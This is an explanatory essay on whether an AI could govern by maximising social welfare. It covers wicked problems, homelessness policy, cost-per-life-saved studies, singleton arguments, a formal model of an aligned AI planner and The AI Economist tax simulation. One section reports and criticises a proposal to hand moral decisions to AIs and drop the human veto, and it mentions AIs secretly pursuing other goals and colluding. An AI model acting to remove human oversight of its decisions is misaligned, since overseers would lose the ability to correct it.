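# Can an AI govern by maximising welfare? Wicked social problems and the limits of optimisation

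## What a wicked problem is, and what it means to optimise policy

A wicked problem is a social problem with no agreed formulation, no point at which it is finished and no agreed test of a solution. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, professors of design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the term its standard meaning in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They were arguing against planners who hoped to treat social policy as a branch of engineering. Some people now have a similar hope for artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that a sufficiently capable AI could run a society by computing the policies that make its members best off. Critics reply, much as Rittel and Webber did, that there is nothing definite to compute in social problems.

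### One problem, stated three ways

The remedy for homelessness in a city such as San Diego depends on what the problem is. If the problem is a shortage of homes that poor people can afford, the remedy is to build more or subsidise rents. If it is addiction, the remedy is treatment, which requires enough treatment places. *The Trump administration wants ‘treatment first’ for homelessness and addiction* (de Marco, 2026) describes local advocates who doubt that San Diego has enough. If the problem is low wages, neither housing nor treatment addresses the root cause, and the city should look at pay and benefits.

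The choice affects how a great deal of money is spent. For more than a decade, United States federal policy followed "Housing First", which gives people a permanent home before expecting them to deal with illness, addiction or unemployment. The Trump administration is now moving funds to "Treatment First" programmes and short-term housing, according to ABC News' *Trump’s shift from 'Housing First' causing upheaval for homelessness programs* (2026). *South County Leaders Turn Away From Housing First* (Hinch, 2026) reports that local politicians south of San Diego have made a similar turn towards treatment, shelter and enforcement.

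Evidence only partly settles why people are homeless. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) surveyed 3,198 homeless adults across California in 2021 and 2022. The respondents' median household income in the six months before they lost their housing was $960 a month, according to UCSF's *Toward a New Understanding* (2023). When asked why they had left their last home, 12% named a loss or cut in income, the most common answer, and only 4% blamed their own substance use, the Times of San Diego reported. These answers give the income account limited support, because 12% is a thin plurality and the event that pushed someone out of a home may differ from whatever keeps that person out. National research cited by ABC News puts the share of homeless adults with a substance use disorder at about two in five. Both sets of figures can be right, and an official could accept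 both without knowing whether to focus on preventing homelessness or on helping people out of it.

The parties also disagree about what counts as success. Federal officials estimated that 745,652 people were homeless on one night in January 2025, 3% fewer than a year earlier but 27% more than in 2013. Scott Turner, the housing secretary, took the rise since 2013 as proof that Housing First had failed, in a statement included in CC News' *HUD Releases 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report to Congress* (2026). Affordable Housing Finance reported that the National Homelessness Law Center, an advocacy group, took the one-year fall as a sign of progress under the previous administration.

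Research can be more useful when people agree on a narrower aim. *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (Head, 2022) cites two systematic reviews which found that prompt social housing makes tenancies more stable and improves the treatment of tenants' health conditions. That is strong evidence for someone who wants stable tenancies, but it will not persuade someone whose main aim is to spend less public money or to get people into work.

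### The planners whom Rittel and Webber answered

In the 1960s, as the United States sent people into space and riots broke out in its cities, many officials concluded that the methods behind the space programme should also work on slums. The chief method was systems analysis, which breaks a large undertaking into parts, models how they interact and looks for the most efficient way to reach a stated goal. Enthusiasm for it shaped Model Cities, a 1966 federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, although the historian von Hoffman notes that nobody knew exactly how rocket science would solve a city's problems. In 1968 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened an Urban Systems Laboratory with money from the Ford Foundation. In *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, Wood (2012) describes how its staff applied heavy computation and models of behaviour to urban problems.

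Rittel had belonged to this school and helped to develop rational design methods early in his career. He broke with it at a Berkeley seminar that the systems theorist C. West Churchman had organised to ask what space technology could teach city managers. At the seminar in 1967, Rittel listed ten differences between scientific and social problems. That December, Churchman (1967) put the term "wicked problems" into print in *Wicked Problems* and credited Rittel with it. Rittel and Webber used "wicked" to mean tricky or malignant, without suggesting that anyone involved was immoral.

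Their contrast was with "tame" problems, whose goal and test of success people settle in advance. Rittel and Webber gave the examples of solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and finding checkmate in five moves. Any of these may defeat a clever person for years, so tame does not mean easy. It means that the solver knows what would count as an answer. Wicked problems, which in their view include nearly all questions of public policy, differ in ten ways:

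1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The information that a planner needs depends on the remedy that the planner has in mind, so nobody can first describe the problem fully and then set about solving it.
2. It has no stopping rule. Chess players can see when the game is over. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
3. Its solutions are good or bad, and never true or false. Chemists can check a formula against common standards, while the people whom a housing plan affects judge it by their own interests and values.
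4. It has no immediate and no ultimate test. A policy sets off consequences that run on for years, and the late ones may outweigh the early ones.
5. Every attempt counts. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then put everything back as it was.
6. It has no complete list of possible solutions. The rules of chess fix every legal move, and nothing comparable fixes what a city might try against street crime.
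7. It is essentially unique. Two cities may be alike in a hundred respects and differ in the one that decides whether a scheme succeeds.
8. It can be seen as a symptom of another problem. Homelessness may be a symptom of high rents, and high rents a symptom of building rules or of a boom in the local economy.
9. People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. Street crime might come from too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity.
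10. The planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists earn no blame for a hypothesis that others later refute, but planners answer for what their plans do to people.

Some items on the list concern what a planner can find out, others concern what people value, and the tenth concerns responsibility. Levine sorts the difficulties in roughly this way in *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, and asks whether a very large AI model might overcome the difficulties of knowledge by modelling a large part of society. The distinction matters for AI because a better forecast would not establish whether the outcome was good. Later scholars, including Head, doubt that problems divide cleanly into two kinds and prefer to speak of degrees.

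### The parts of an optimisation problem

Rittel and Webber described an ideal planning system that would continuously search for goals, forecast changes, invent strategies, simulate their effects, monitor the public and correct its own errors. They judged it "unattainable" and questioned whether anyone should want it. Levine observes that many people today imagine AI works this way, or soon will.

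To optimise is to pick, from the available options, the one that does best on a stated quantity. An optimisation problem has four parts, and a city's homelessness budget can supply all of them:

- The options are the actions open to the decision-maker: build flats, open treatment beds, top up rents, or some mixture.
- The constraints are limits that no option may break, however well it would otherwise do. A budget is one, and a ban on detaining people without a court order might be another.
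- The world model predicts how the society will change if the city takes a given action. In the formal version that Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use, it takes the present state of society and an action, and gives the probability of moving to any other state.
- The objective is the quantity that the system is told to make as large or as small as possible, such as the number of people in stable homes after two years.

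The procedure is then mechanical. The system discards the options that break a constraint, predicts the results of the rest, scores those results by the objective and selects the option with the best score. If it must decide repeatedly as conditions change, it looks for a decision rule that specifies an action for each situation. Computer scientists call such a rule a "policy", a term easily confused with government policy.

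Separating these parts makes it easier to see exactly what people disagree about. Two officials may both want fewer people on the street and differ only over the world model, because one blames addiction and the other blames rents. Data could in principle resolve that disagreement. If one official wants people sober and the other wants them indoors, they differ over the objective, and they may still disagree after accepting all the same forecasts. Real disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement, which is partly why they last.

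Problems can lack these parts to different degrees. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) gives three cases, each more difficult than the last. In a factory, an AI system can monitor a machine's vibrations and flag a component that is about to fail, and hardly anyone will dispute the aim or the method. In a school, most people want pupils to learn more, but using a system that tracks their behaviour and friendships for this purpose leads to disputes about privacy and the role of teachers. People may agree on the objective here but still disagree about the constraints and the acceptable options. In the last case, somebody asks AI for "better" political decisions. Until people say what they mean by "better", the system has no objective to maximise.

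A social welfare function is one proposal for filling that gap. It is a rule that takes the welfare levels of all the members of a society and returns a single score for the society. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person; theories differ on whether it consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of goods such as health and friendship. A social welfare function includes everyone, unlike an ordinary target such as minimising a city's January street count, which leaves out the family sleeping on a cousin's floor and everyone else who is not on the street.

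An AI that maximises welfare also needs a rule for combining different people's welfare. Suppose a town has three people, and each person's welfare is scored from 0 to 10. One plan would leave them at 9, 8 and 2, and another at 6, 6 and 5. The first plan is better by 19 to 17 if the rule is to add up the scores, but the second is better by 5 to 2 if the rule is to look only at the worst-off person. The rules lead to different choices even though the forecasts and the facts about each person are the same. Economists have formulas for both rules and for many in between. The example also makes the large assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

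### Three degrees of delegation

People who argue about AI in government often have quite different transfers of power in mind.

The mildest role for an AI system in government is advisory. It forecasts what various policies would do, and people decide. Governments already rely on models that no single person fully understands. Levine mentions the integrated assessment models of climate economics, which combine thousands of published findings to estimate the effects of carbon emissions and the costs and benefits of proposed remedies. Such a model can be badly wrong and can influence ministers a great deal, but they remain free to ignore it.

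A larger step is to let an AI choose the means to aims that people set. A legislature might tell an AI system to halve homelessness within a fixed budget and let it choose the programmes. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points to a precedent in administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. Legislatures delegate tasks to agencies that know more than they do but may drift from their original goals, and courts have developed rules on when legislatures may delegate and under what supervision. A whole government run this way would be an AI technocracy, in which AI systems choose and carry out policies while people set the goals. The autonomous government that Berdoz and Wattenhofer model, which could set tax rates and public spending, is an extreme case. Its objective combines citizens' reports of their own satisfaction using a formula fixed in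 advance, but there are no elections.

In the most complete form, the AI would also decide what counts as welfare. It would settle whether a good life is a pleasant one or one in which people get what they want, whose lives count, and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Nobody would have given it an objective in the ordinary sense, because finding one would be part of its job.

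An argument for one of these arrangements rarely supports the next. An AI's skill at forecasting is a reason to consult it but only a weak reason to obey it. A system can also easily move from choosing means to choosing aims without anyone noticing. For example, a system told to halve homelessness must decide whether a dormitory bed counts as a home, unless somebody has specified this.

Official titles don't reliably show which arrangement is in place. Albania gave ministerial rank to Diella, a chatbot that a state agency had built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government presented it as a way to fight corruption (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026). Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees behind the appointment. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in November 2026, partly on the grounds that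 the decrees had created no new ministry, according to *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD* (Koha Jonë, 2026). An AI "minister" might do anything from answering questions to awarding contracts, so one has to check which decisions people have actually handed over to it.

All three arrangements raise the question of whether there is an objective to hand over at all. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, a 2026 paper, lists the lack of a "stable objective function" among the defining problems of wicked systems, while Berdoz and Wattenhofer build one from the satisfaction of individual citizens. Even if such an objective exists, it is still unclear whether an AI that pursued it, however competently, would be governing for human welfare.

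## The case for letting AI maximise social welfare

The case for the fullest delegation, in which an AI decides what counts as welfare as well as how to promote it, rests on three independent arguments. The first, which analysts of public spending developed decades ago without AI in mind, is that governments already trade lives against money and do it badly because they never write down the terms of the trade. The second is that only a power above the competing parties can end contests that all of them lose. The third and most ambitious is that AI systems could become better judges of right and wrong than people.

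### The prices hidden in a budget

One argument for letting an AI maximise welfare is that governments can't avoid weighing one good against another. A government that spends its last million dollars on guard rails instead of vaccines has ranked the two, whatever its ministers believe about the value of life. A speed limit likewise sets a rate of exchange between deaths and travel time. GiveWell, which recommends charities, makes the same point about donors. It quotes someone who is happy to count the malaria infections that bed nets avert but won't judge whether health matters more than being able to buy a roof. GiveWell replies that anyone who gives to one charity over another has already made such a judgement implicitly. On this view, since weights are unavoidable, people should state them, apply them consistently, and let a capable optimiser find the best allocation.

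The best-known evidence comes from Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tengs and colleagues, collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. Some paid for themselves, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

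In a 1996 book chapter, Tengs and Graham asked how many more years of life the same spending could have saved. They took the 185 measures with national data, estimated how far each was already in use, and added up the costs and the years of life saved. They then reallocated the same total on paper, funding the measures with the lowest cost per year of life saved first, until the money ran out. Tengs gave the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank. The existing pattern of spending cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The reallocated spending would have saved 1,230,000.

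According to Heinzerling's *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the 1996 chapter estimated the gain at 60,200 additional lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before and kept $31.1 billion. This amount exceeds the total outlay, presumably because Tengs and Graham counted costs net of savings, and some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more than they cost.

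Individual comparisons are starker than the totals. For each year of life saved, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million, roughly 23,000 times as much. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from emission control to screening would have covered the 20% of black newborns who went untested and added 192 years of life annually.

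Tengs also tried several spending rules on ten of the measures, with a fixed budget of about $210 million:

| How the money is spent | Years of life saved annually |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Measures with the largest benefit first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures affecting the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

Every rule beat the existing pattern, and the crude rule of helping the most people first achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any consistent rule, though ten measures are too few to generalise from.

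Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, found serious faults in the larger study. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only eleven of those into force. Yet Tengs testified that she and Graham had treated just twenty of the 185 as unimplemented. They must therefore have counted the cost of at least 59 rules that the agency never put into force as existing spending that could be moved elsewhere. Tengs replied that, according to the experts they had consulted, firms might have adopted some controls without a rule. Heinzerling thought this implausible for controls that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved, and she seems right. Some measures also appeared more than once, including the phosphorus plants, which were listed five times.

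The calculation also depended on contested moral choices. Tengs and Graham counted years of life, so saving a young person counted for more than saving an old one. They also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, which makes a year of life 42 years away worth about an eighth of a year now. Cancer mostly develops late in life and long after exposure, so these choices make preventing it look like poor value. They did not count non-fatal illness or damage to ecosystems at all.

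The figure of 60,200 lives is therefore unreliable, and nobody can correct it from the public record, because Tengs and Graham did not publish which measures they had counted as implemented. The evidence for the underlying inconsistency is stronger. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, had already compared 57 life-saving programmes and found striking disparities in cost per life saved. They also found that, within a broad range, the money value assigned to a life usually did not change which policy ranked best. This supports making trade-offs explicit, since people who disagree about the exact weights can often agree on the decision. It also weakens the case for an AI ruler, because almost any reasonable weights lead to the same decision when the gap is 23,000-fold.

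A team of about twenty people produced the ranking in the 1990s, so computing power was never the obstacle. Reallocating the money was harder because it did not sit in a single budget. The study combined public and private spending, and the money at a phosphorus plant belongs to its owner. A legislature would have to relax the rule, tax the firm and allocate the proceeds to hospitals. An AI with authority over the whole economy could do that in one step, but so could an elected government that had decided to use explicit weights.

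Graham ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2001 to 2006. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, he later argued that this kind of analysis helped to advance protective rules, including limits on diesel exhaust, under a government friendly to business. He defends using such analysis to inform officials, who still make the decisions. Advocates of measuring everything on a single scale need a further premise, which they often look for in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

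### Races that nobody inside can stop

Explicit weights achieve little when nobody has the power to act on them. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, collects situations of this kind. One is a lake shared by 1,000 fish farms, and Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, goes through the numbers. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all 1,000 pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700.

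An owner who unplugs the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra dirt, a gain of $299 however many of the others are filtering. A purely selfish owner therefore unplugs, even though all the owners can foresee the result. Alexander saw the same structure in arms races and cut-throat markets, and feared that competition would eventually eliminate everything people value that does not help them win. He wanted a superintelligent AI to rule over the competitors as a "Gardener" and optimise for human values. He admitted that central control could produce a Stalin, but saw no other way out.

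In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced a more general concept, the singleton, which he defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could stop an arms race, or a race to colonise space that used up the resources the colonists were competing for. Bostrom's premise is that many independent powers may be unable to solve such problems.

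Nintil rejects the view of human nature behind the fish farm example. People care about their families, friends and reputations, and most of their dealings repeat, so they can reward cooperation and punish cheating. Experimenters have found that even real prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such traps. PayPal and its rival X.com, which had been working themselves to exhaustion to beat each other, merged in 2000. This is good evidence about people who know each other and will meet again, but weaker evidence about a thousand strangers, or about states that might not survive one misjudged act of trust. The merger also slightly supports Alexander's argument, since the two companies ended their race by putting both under one management.

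The fish farmers could solve their problem with much less than a Gardener, though. A lake authority that could inspect filters and fine offenders more than $299 a month would make filtering in each farmer's own interest. It would not need a theory of welfare or any knowledge of how well people's lives are going. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a democratic world republic, or even a moral code whose followers enforced it everywhere. A superintelligent singleton might only keep the peace in the background while people pursued their own goals.

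No authority has the reach to control races between states, so the coordination argument identifies a real gap. A power that fills it must be able to enforce an agreement, but whether it should also choose the aims of everyone under it is a separate question, and Bostrom's account of the dangers suggests caution. When one country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks because there would be no other states, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

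### Handing moral judgement to AI

Neither argument so far gives a reason to let an AI decide what is good. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) tries to give one in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, which published it in its newsletter. Defenders of AI technocracy such as the scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra leave the aims to people, but Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that revise their aims as they reason about ethics and act on their conclusions.

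He argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, since engineers can design them with moral aims in mind, whereas no moral aim guided human evolution. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to govern when technology is changing faster than people can deliberate. His deeper argument is about moral error. Past societies routinely tortured criminals, exploited foreigners and oppressed people because of their race or sex, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have made no comparable mistake. Better information may not be enough to correct such mistakes, since many people already believe they should give more to charity or stop eating meat but don't act on that belief.

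To show what is at stake, he ranks three futures from best to worst: one that follows the correct values, one that follows a compromise among reasonable values, and one that nobody steers. He guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before it. These guesses depend heavily on the expectation that almost all future minds will be digital and that most of the resources that matter lie in space. He is also open to a deal in which AIs decide what happens beyond the solar system and humans keep full control within it, so the residents of San Diego would still have to settle their own housing policy.

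Before people hand over most critical decisions, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to meet six conditions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that they are not secretly pursuing other goals.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they want to find moral truths, sometimes reach views that people do not hold, and change their minds for good reasons.
- **No lock-in:** they do not try to fix their present values permanently.
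- **Coherence:** their preferences stay stable unless they meet a good reason to change them.
- **Intelligence:** they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and vastly superior to people before they take over most of them.
- **Testing:** they have done well at lower stakes, for example in running a company, and then in a period when people make the major decisions in consultation with them.

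Under this proposal, the AI should handle moral disagreement by finding and following the objective moral facts, if there are any. If there are none, it should act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. In one illustration, 50% of the seats go to totalists, who want the largest sum of welfare; 30% to people with a person-affecting view, who see no moral reason to create extra happy people; and 20% to critical-level theorists, who think an extra life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold.

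The theories can disagree sharply. For example, one population might have a million people with welfare of 1 each, and another 100,000 people with welfare of 8 each. Totalists prefer the larger population because it has more total welfare (1,000,000 versus 800,000). A critical-level theorist with a threshold of 2 subtracts 2 from each person's welfare before adding, so the larger population scores minus 1,000,000, which is worse than having nobody at all, and the smaller one scores plus 600,000.

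A parliament also needs a voting rule. Under simple majority, the totalists' 50% lets them block any proposal, and they need only one of the other groups to pass one. The theory with 20% of the seats therefore has the same bargaining power as the theory with 30%. Another rule would distribute power differently, and choosing between the rules is itself a moral decision. Allocating the seats is also difficult because they are supposed to reflect what people would believe after ideal reflection, and no data set records that. One reader who replied on Forethought's newsletter thought a superintelligence could easily assess everyone's values. Another complained that people keep giving wrong explanations of why he voted for Brexit, and doubted that even a superintelligence could infer his values from that vote.

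Philosophical aptitude is the hardest of the six conditions to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether an AI surpasses the best humans. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is careful, but they disagree about population ethics, so they cannot grade an AI's answers on it. In a podcast discussion with him, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubted that AIs could judge their own philosophy well enough. The two also discussed training several AIs differently and checking whether their views converge. This would help to expose accidents of training, but not a mistake that all the AIs had absorbed from the same human writings.

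Another of Forethought's readers warned that whoever has the technical means to alter an AI could let it be wise and kind until people had handed over power, and then rewrite it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI controlled by a corporation or a state would presumably not be virtuous in the first place. This doesn't answer the objection, because an AI that is virtuous at the hand-over could still be changed later. His essay offers a better safeguard, which is to act only when AIs from several companies agree and to have outside investigators watch for collusion. A conspirator would then have to corrupt more systems.

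He insists that his claim is conditional, and as a conditional claim it has some force. If people had an AI that they knew to be aligned, wise and incorruptible, they would be foolish to ignore its moral advice. The argument also gives a good reason not to build today's moral opinions permanently into powerful machines. People can act on both points while still making the decisions themselves.

### Whether people should keep a veto

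The obvious compromise is to let people veto the AI's proposals. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for a transitional period but opposes it afterwards. He argues that giving people a veto over a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would also use the veto where it does the most harm, because they readily accept the corrections they mind least, and the errors that remain are the ones they most want to keep, such as indifference to the suffering of wild animals. And requiring human approval for everything may be too slow in an emergency.

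Chess is an awkward comparison because Rittel and Webber used it as an example of a tame problem. Everyone can see who won, so everyone has grounds for trusting Carlsen over the beginner. Nobody has a comparable record of results for moral judgement, and running a company does not provide one, because a company can be judged by its profits. The point about resistance has a similar weakness. People would resist both a profound moral correction and a monstrous mistake, and they may be unable to tell which is which when they have to decide.

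A veto can be worth keeping even if people usually misuse it. Suppose they block nine good proposals for every disastrous one. The veto is still worthwhile if the disaster would do more than nine times as much harm as a good proposal does good, and Bentham's Bulldog expects both the possible benefits and the possible harms to be enormous. A better objection is that a veto slows decisions down, but this applies to urgent ones, and few questions about housing, schools or taxes must be settled within an hour.

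His own essay would leave humans something close to a veto. If humans hand control to AI early, he wants a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, for taking it back. This would work only if the AI gave up power to people whose judgement it had good reason to think worse than its own, and if people could still recognise a bad ruler after years of leaving the decisions to it.

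## A formal model and a simulated economy in which an AI sets policy

Bentham's Bulldog would test an AI on small decisions before people trusted it with large ones. Berdoz and Wattenhofer, of ETH Zürich, think that testing is not enough for an AI that governs, because one bad decision could outweigh the benefits of all the good ones. They want proof that the AI will choose well before it starts governing. To get that proof, they had to state exactly what an AI planner (an AI system that chooses public policies to maximise an objective) would be maximising, and how much it would need to know.

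### One score for a whole society

In the model, a state is a complete description of society at one moment, down to each person's circumstances. Every citizen has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the states that the citizen prefers. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that such a function exists for anyone who can rank all the states consistently and whose preferences have no abrupt jumps. The ranking determines only the order of the numbers, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 20, 300 can represent the same ranking. Citizens in the model report their satisfaction on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, which keeps the numbers finite but does not make them comparable between people.

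The next ingredient is a social welfare function. Here Berdoz and Wattenhofer borrow a result from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Suppose that the function must cope with any pattern of utilities, must rank one state above another if everybody does, must compare two states without regard to any third, and must treat all citizens alike. Given some further technical conditions, it has to be a power mean:

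$$W_q = \left(\frac{u_1^q + u_2^q + \dots + u_N^q}{N}\right)^{1/q}$$

N is the number of citizens, the u's are their utilities, and q is a number that somebody has to choose. When q is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of q give more weight to people with low utilities. At q = 0 the formula is undefined, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of the N utilities. As q falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

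Suppose that a town with three citizens must choose among three policies:

| Policy | Citizens' utilities | Mean (q = 1) | Geometric mean (q = 0) | Minimum (q = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | **7.00** | 4.64 | 1 |
| B | 8, 6, 3 | 5.67 | **5.24** | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | **4** |

Each policy is best under one of the rules. Policy B is best for any q between about −3.4 and 0.26, A is best above that range, and C is best below it. The choice of q depends on how much inequality people will accept for a higher total. It also depends on how far one person's utility can be compared with another's, which economists dispute.

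In the model, anything other than utility can only break ties. A fair trial or a kept promise affects the planner's choice only if it changes citizens' utilities or if two states have exactly the same score.

Policies have effects for years, so the planner must also add up welfare over time. It discounts the future, as Tengs and Graham did. It gives full weight to the next period's score, multiplies the following one by a discount factor γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With yearly periods, a γ of 0.95 is close to their rate of 5% a year. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify discounting by saying that people prefer immediate rewards. Rittel and Webber had objected that the late consequences of a policy may outweigh the early ones. Choosing a discount factor meets that objection only by assumption, since it fixes in advance how little the late consequences count, even though they still happen.

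In this model, an AI is therefore aligned if and only if it always takes the action with the highest expected discounted social welfare. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment, which is roughly that an AI does what people intend. An AI could satisfy the definition while doing something most citizens would vote against, for instance if the gains to a minority were large enough.

### How good the forecasts must be

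No real planner will find the best action every time, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a weaker standard. A decision rule is "probably approximately aligned" if, from any starting state, it comes within some tolerance ε of the best achievable welfare, with at least some chosen probability. They prove that a computer could in principle run such a rule, provided that the error of its world model stays below a limit:

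$$D_{KL} < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}{8\,(\Delta W)^2}$$

ΔW is the gap between the highest and the lowest possible discounted welfare. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far forecast probabilities are from the true ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of true to forecast probability, averaged over all possible outcomes with the true probabilities as weights. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

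Suppose a society will tolerate a loss of 10% of the welfare range and uses a discount factor of 0.95. The limit is then 0.01 × 0.05⁴ ÷ 8, or about 8 in a billion, and the world model has to meet it for every action in every state. A model that put the chance of some event at 50.006% when the truth was 50% would only just meet the limit. A statistician would need about 64 million independent observations to estimate even one such probability that precisely. If the government cares more about the future and uses a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 625 times stricter.

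The theorem shows that this degree of accuracy is sufficient, but a much less accurate model might also be enough, so these figures don't prove that planning is hopeless. The limit is clearly too cautious. Even if a society tolerated losing the entire welfare range, so that any decision rule would pass, the formula would still require an error below 8 in ten million. However, the theorem doesn't provide a guarantee for any planner with a realistic world model.

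The planner in the proof simulates many possible next states for each available action, then tries every action from each of those states, and so on. It asks a random sample of citizens to score the imagined states, averages the scores and picks the action with the best total. If the planner has ten actions to choose from, the same tolerance and a perfect world model, the formulas require it to look at least 144 steps ahead and draw about three trillion simulated outcomes for each action at each step. The number of simulated states would have more than 1,900 digits. If the welfare function is the mean, the planner must also poll about 98% of a country of 340 million people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that their method is demanding and suggest that someone may find a more efficient one, though that would not make the forecasts more accurate.

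They also concede several assumptions that real policy would break:

- Citizens' preferences never change. A school system exists partly to change them.
- The population never changes. Cheaper housing in San Diego would attract newcomers, and the model has no way to say whether their welfare should have counted beforehand.
- Citizens can observe and judge entire states of society. Somebody scoring a future San Diego would need to take in everyone's rents, jobs and health, and not only their own street.
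- A given utility means the same at different times, so a 7 today is as good as a 7 in twenty years.

The conditions on the welfare function also leave out incentive compatibility, the requirement that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A citizen who knew that a low score would bring more public money to their neighbourhood would have a good reason to give one.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such a rule could be a primary tool for social decisions, since it would maximise a "dubious approximation of social welfare". They propose a more modest tool, a filter on the decisions of another AI whose workings nobody understands. For each action, the filter estimates how well society could do if it were governed as well as possible from then on. It blocks the action if that estimate, less a margin for error, falls below a chosen minimum. If no action passes, the AI stops.

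This filter can work with much less accurate forecasts, but they still need some accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.95, the formula's margin for error covers the whole range of possible scores once the KL divergence reaches about one in a thousand, and the filter then blocks everything. That divergence corresponds to forecasting 52.4% for an even chance. This limit is over 100,000 times more lenient than the one for near-optimal planning, which gives governments a reason to consider using AI to block disastrous decisions before they consider using it to make the best ones. The theorem assumes that forecasts can be this accurate, and how to achieve even that is a separate problem.

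### Taxes in a world of wood and stone

One way around the lack of an accurate world model is to build an artificial society and govern that. The best-known attempt, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Simulated workers learned how to earn a living under whatever taxes they faced, while a simulated government learned which taxes led to the best results once the workers had adapted.

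The workers lived on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, where they could move, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each house earned its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A worker's reward rose with money, though each extra coin added less, and fell with effort. Each run lasted ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it shared the revenue equally among the workers. The planner could observe the workers' possessions and the market prices but not the workers' skills.

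Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. The first was a weighted sum of the workers' utilities in which poorer workers counted for more. The second was productivity, meaning total income, multiplied by an equality index that runs from 0 (one worker has everything) to 1 (all have the same). For example, four workers with 10 coins each score 40 × 1 = 40. If they have 100, 20, 10 and 10 coins instead, total income is 140 but the index falls to a third, so the score rises to about 47. The second objective can therefore increase even when inequality grows sharply, provided output grows enough, and it does not include how hard anyone has worked.

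Training the workers and the planner together is unstable, because the workers' best behaviour changes whenever the taxes do. Workers who met high taxes before they had learned to earn anything could learn that work never pays, and stop working. The researchers therefore introduced the costs of labour gradually, then exposed the workers to random taxes, and only then let the planner start optimising.

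The main benchmark for the planner was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how much less people earn when taxes rise. In a very simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, the formula is right in theory, and the AI planner arrived at nearly the same taxes, which was a useful check on the method. In the world of wood and stone with four workers, the planner scored 8% higher than the formula on the weighted sum of utilities and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers in the same layout, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

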